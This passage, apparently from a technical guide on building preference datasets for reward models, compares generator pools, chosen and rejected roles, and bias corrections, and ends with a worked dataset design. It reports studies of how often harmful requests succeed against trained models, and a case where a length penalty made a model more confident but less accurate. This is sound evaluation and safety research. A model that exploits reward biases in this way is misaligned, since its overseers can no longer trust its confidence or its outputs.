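*AIR* has the most direct evidence on roles. It again trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, using data in which half the responses were the model's own and half came from other models. With this mix, the trained model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks when the annotator's scores decided which response was chosen, 23.4 when its own response was always chosen, and 15.9 when the other model's response was always chosen. It had averaged 16.9 before training.

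*AIR*'s explanation is that the trained model learns to recognise its own text instead of quality. The quality gaps may also have differed, because the fixed-role versions paired high-scoring chosen responses with low-scoring rejected ones. In a separate test on a scale from 0 to 9, gaps of 2 or 3 did 1.3 points better than gaps of 1 and 5.4 points better than gaps of 4 or more. This seems to conflict with DeltaUCB's success and with the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. The judges, scales and pools all differ, so a builder should test gap sizes in a pilot instead of copying one from these studies.

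Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, go further and question whether a dataset needs other models at all. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on seven kinds of preference data with 10,000 prompts each. On five general benchmarks, each model's average score varied by at most 2 points across the seven kinds of data. Safety varied more. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the six models. GPT-4o judged each model's responses to 100 requests.

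| Chosen and rejected responses | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Human-preferred response over the model's own | 57% |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% |
| Best and worst from six similar models | 28% |
| The original human-labelled pairs | 26% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | 22% |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 14% |

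A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the last row and in both pools. Self-generated pairs came first for all six models, though for some the lead over the 11-model pool is within the noise of 100 requests. A cruder measure in the appendix counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase. It reverses the order, with attack success rates of 36% for the 11-model pool and 54% for self-generated pairs. GPT-4o's judgment is probably the better guide, since a response can be harmless without containing a stock refusal phrase, but it is still unclear which of these two designs is better.

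These results agree with those of Curci and colleagues more than the title *More is Less* suggests. The three worst rows all have fixed roles, and in both papers a judged pool beats fixed roles on the measure where the designs differ. Both papers also explain the poor results the same way. Wang and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's chosen responses from the model's own rejected ones almost perfectly, and that the training loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Curci and colleagues also found that training was easy but results were poor.

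Results on general benchmarks agree less well. Wang and colleagues' general benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense through multiple-choice questions, whereas Curci and colleagues' largest gains were on following written instructions. Averages also hide changes on individual benchmarks. One Mistral model scored 0.50 on TruthfulQA and 0.37 on MMLU with pairs that included GPT-4o's responses, compared with 0.39 and 0.47 with the original data.

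Curci and colleagues would remedy the problem by adding generators, whereas Wang and colleagues would remove all but one. Curci and colleagues never tested repeated sampling from a single model. *AIR* did so on general tasks, where pairs made only from the model's own responses scored 2.6 points below the half-and-half mix. The evidence therefore favours a judged mixture for general use and gives some support to single-model pairs for safety prompts.

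The two papers also seem to differ on how much separability to aim for. Curci and colleagues want spurious features to predict the label no better than chance, while Wang and colleagues got the safest models when their classifier did moderately well. Both can be right, because a classifier that sees the whole response can also use legitimate differences, such as whether the response is a refusal of a harmful request.

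Prompting one model for variety is the design with the least evidence to support it. It helped a dataset capture differences in values in the earlier experiment with PRISM's prompts, but none of these papers compares a reward model trained on such data with reward models trained on data from the other designs. Melikidze and colleagues gave every generator a random principle to follow, as in UltraFeedback, but didn't vary this in their main comparison.

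### Correcting one cue at a time

If chosen responses are longer, equalising length may not be enough to remove the differences between generators. Wang and colleagues equalised length in their human-preferred pairs, and attack success went from 51% to 49%. Removing stray formatting gave 60%, and matching the two responses on relevance gave 53%. With 100 requests, none of these changes is clearly different from zero. That isn't surprising, since word choice alone usually reveals the generator.

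Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed the problem. Neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy occurred in runs without the penalty. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it.

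Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can always show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or gone too far. The same scores are compatible with all three outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the model later trained against the reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none reported with enough information to determine the outcome.

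That result came from changing the reward, not the generators, so it applies to pool design only by analogy. But the same thing could easily happen when a team changes its generators. If it replaces wordy strong generators with terse ones that also sound more certain, it has exchanged a length gap for a confidence gap. After any change to the pool, the team should measure every feature again, then train a language model with the new reward model and check at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the language model's responses.

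### A worked specification

Suppose a team can afford 40,000 labels for a general-purpose reward model. It also wants to check whether raters actually like lists, a preference that others have found in reward models trained on UltraFeedback.

Twelve models generate the training responses: a small, a medium and a large one from each of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. No experiment has shown that twelve is the right number, but it lets each family's style appear at three levels of quality while leaving a usable number of response pairs for every pairing of models. Llama models generate responses only for the test set.

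| Who writes the two responses | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Two families, same size | 18,000 |
| Two families, one size apart | 9,000 |
| Two families, large against small | 3,000 |
| One generator, sampled twice | 6,000 |
| Test set: two Llama models | 2,000 |
| Test set: one Llama model and one of the twelve | 2,000 |

The 6,000 single-generator pairs use most of the safety prompts and enough ordinary prompts to test whether a preference for lists persists when the same model wrote both responses.

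**Roles.** The annotator decides every label, and the team balances how often each model's responses are chosen or rejected by adjusting how often each pair of models is matched. Suppose the larger model wins 70% of the time when the two are one size apart and 85% when they are two apart, and models of equal size are even. If every match-up between families were equally common, large models would win 68% of their pairs and small ones 32%. With the match-up numbers in the table, these rates narrow to 60% and 40%.

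Now take a habit that appears in 70% of large models' responses, 50% of medium ones' and 30% of small ones'. If the labels depend only on which generator wrote the response, the habit picks out the chosen response this often:

| Design | Single-feature accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed pair, large over small | 70% |
| All match-ups between families equally common | 55% |
| The 30,000 mixed-family pairs above | 53% |

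Most of the improvement comes from dropping fixed roles. Further balancing helps a little but reduces contrast somewhat, so it isn't worth forcing. If one family is much better than the rest, the team can pair its medium model with the others' large ones. It shouldn't balance the data by discarding pairs that the better family won, because the remaining labels would understate how good that family's responses are.

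For each response, the generator is randomly told to write in paragraphs, told to use lists, or given no instruction on format. List use then varies within every generator for reasons unrelated to its ability. If responses with the list instruction win more often than others from the same generator, raters probably like lists or something else that the instruction changes.

A well-documented preference dataset records the generator's exact version, the date, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, and the sampling settings for every response, including those not used in any pair. For every pair, it records the annotator's version, the original scores, the rule used to select the pair, and any reward model used to filter it. Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate the average sycophancy of the generators behind Tülu 3's chosen and rejected responses because they had no such records for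 that dataset.

The new dataset's family overlap with UltraFeedback is zero, or 6% if Bard and Gemma count as one Google family, so agreement between the two datasets on lists would be informative. Agreement with OLMo 2's data would be less informative, because that pool already includes Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. Before buying the full set of labels, the team runs all twelve generators on 500 prompts, measures how often each feature appears, and tries the "Are you sure?" test on each model. It also collects about 1,000 trial labels, or roughly 20 for each of the 54 match-ups between families, to get a rough win rate for each size of model. The team can then use these measurements to predict the accuracy of every feature it wants the reward model to ignore. Replacing a generator at this stage means running 500 prompts again, whereas doing so after labelling would mean replacing more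 than 5,000 labelled pairs.
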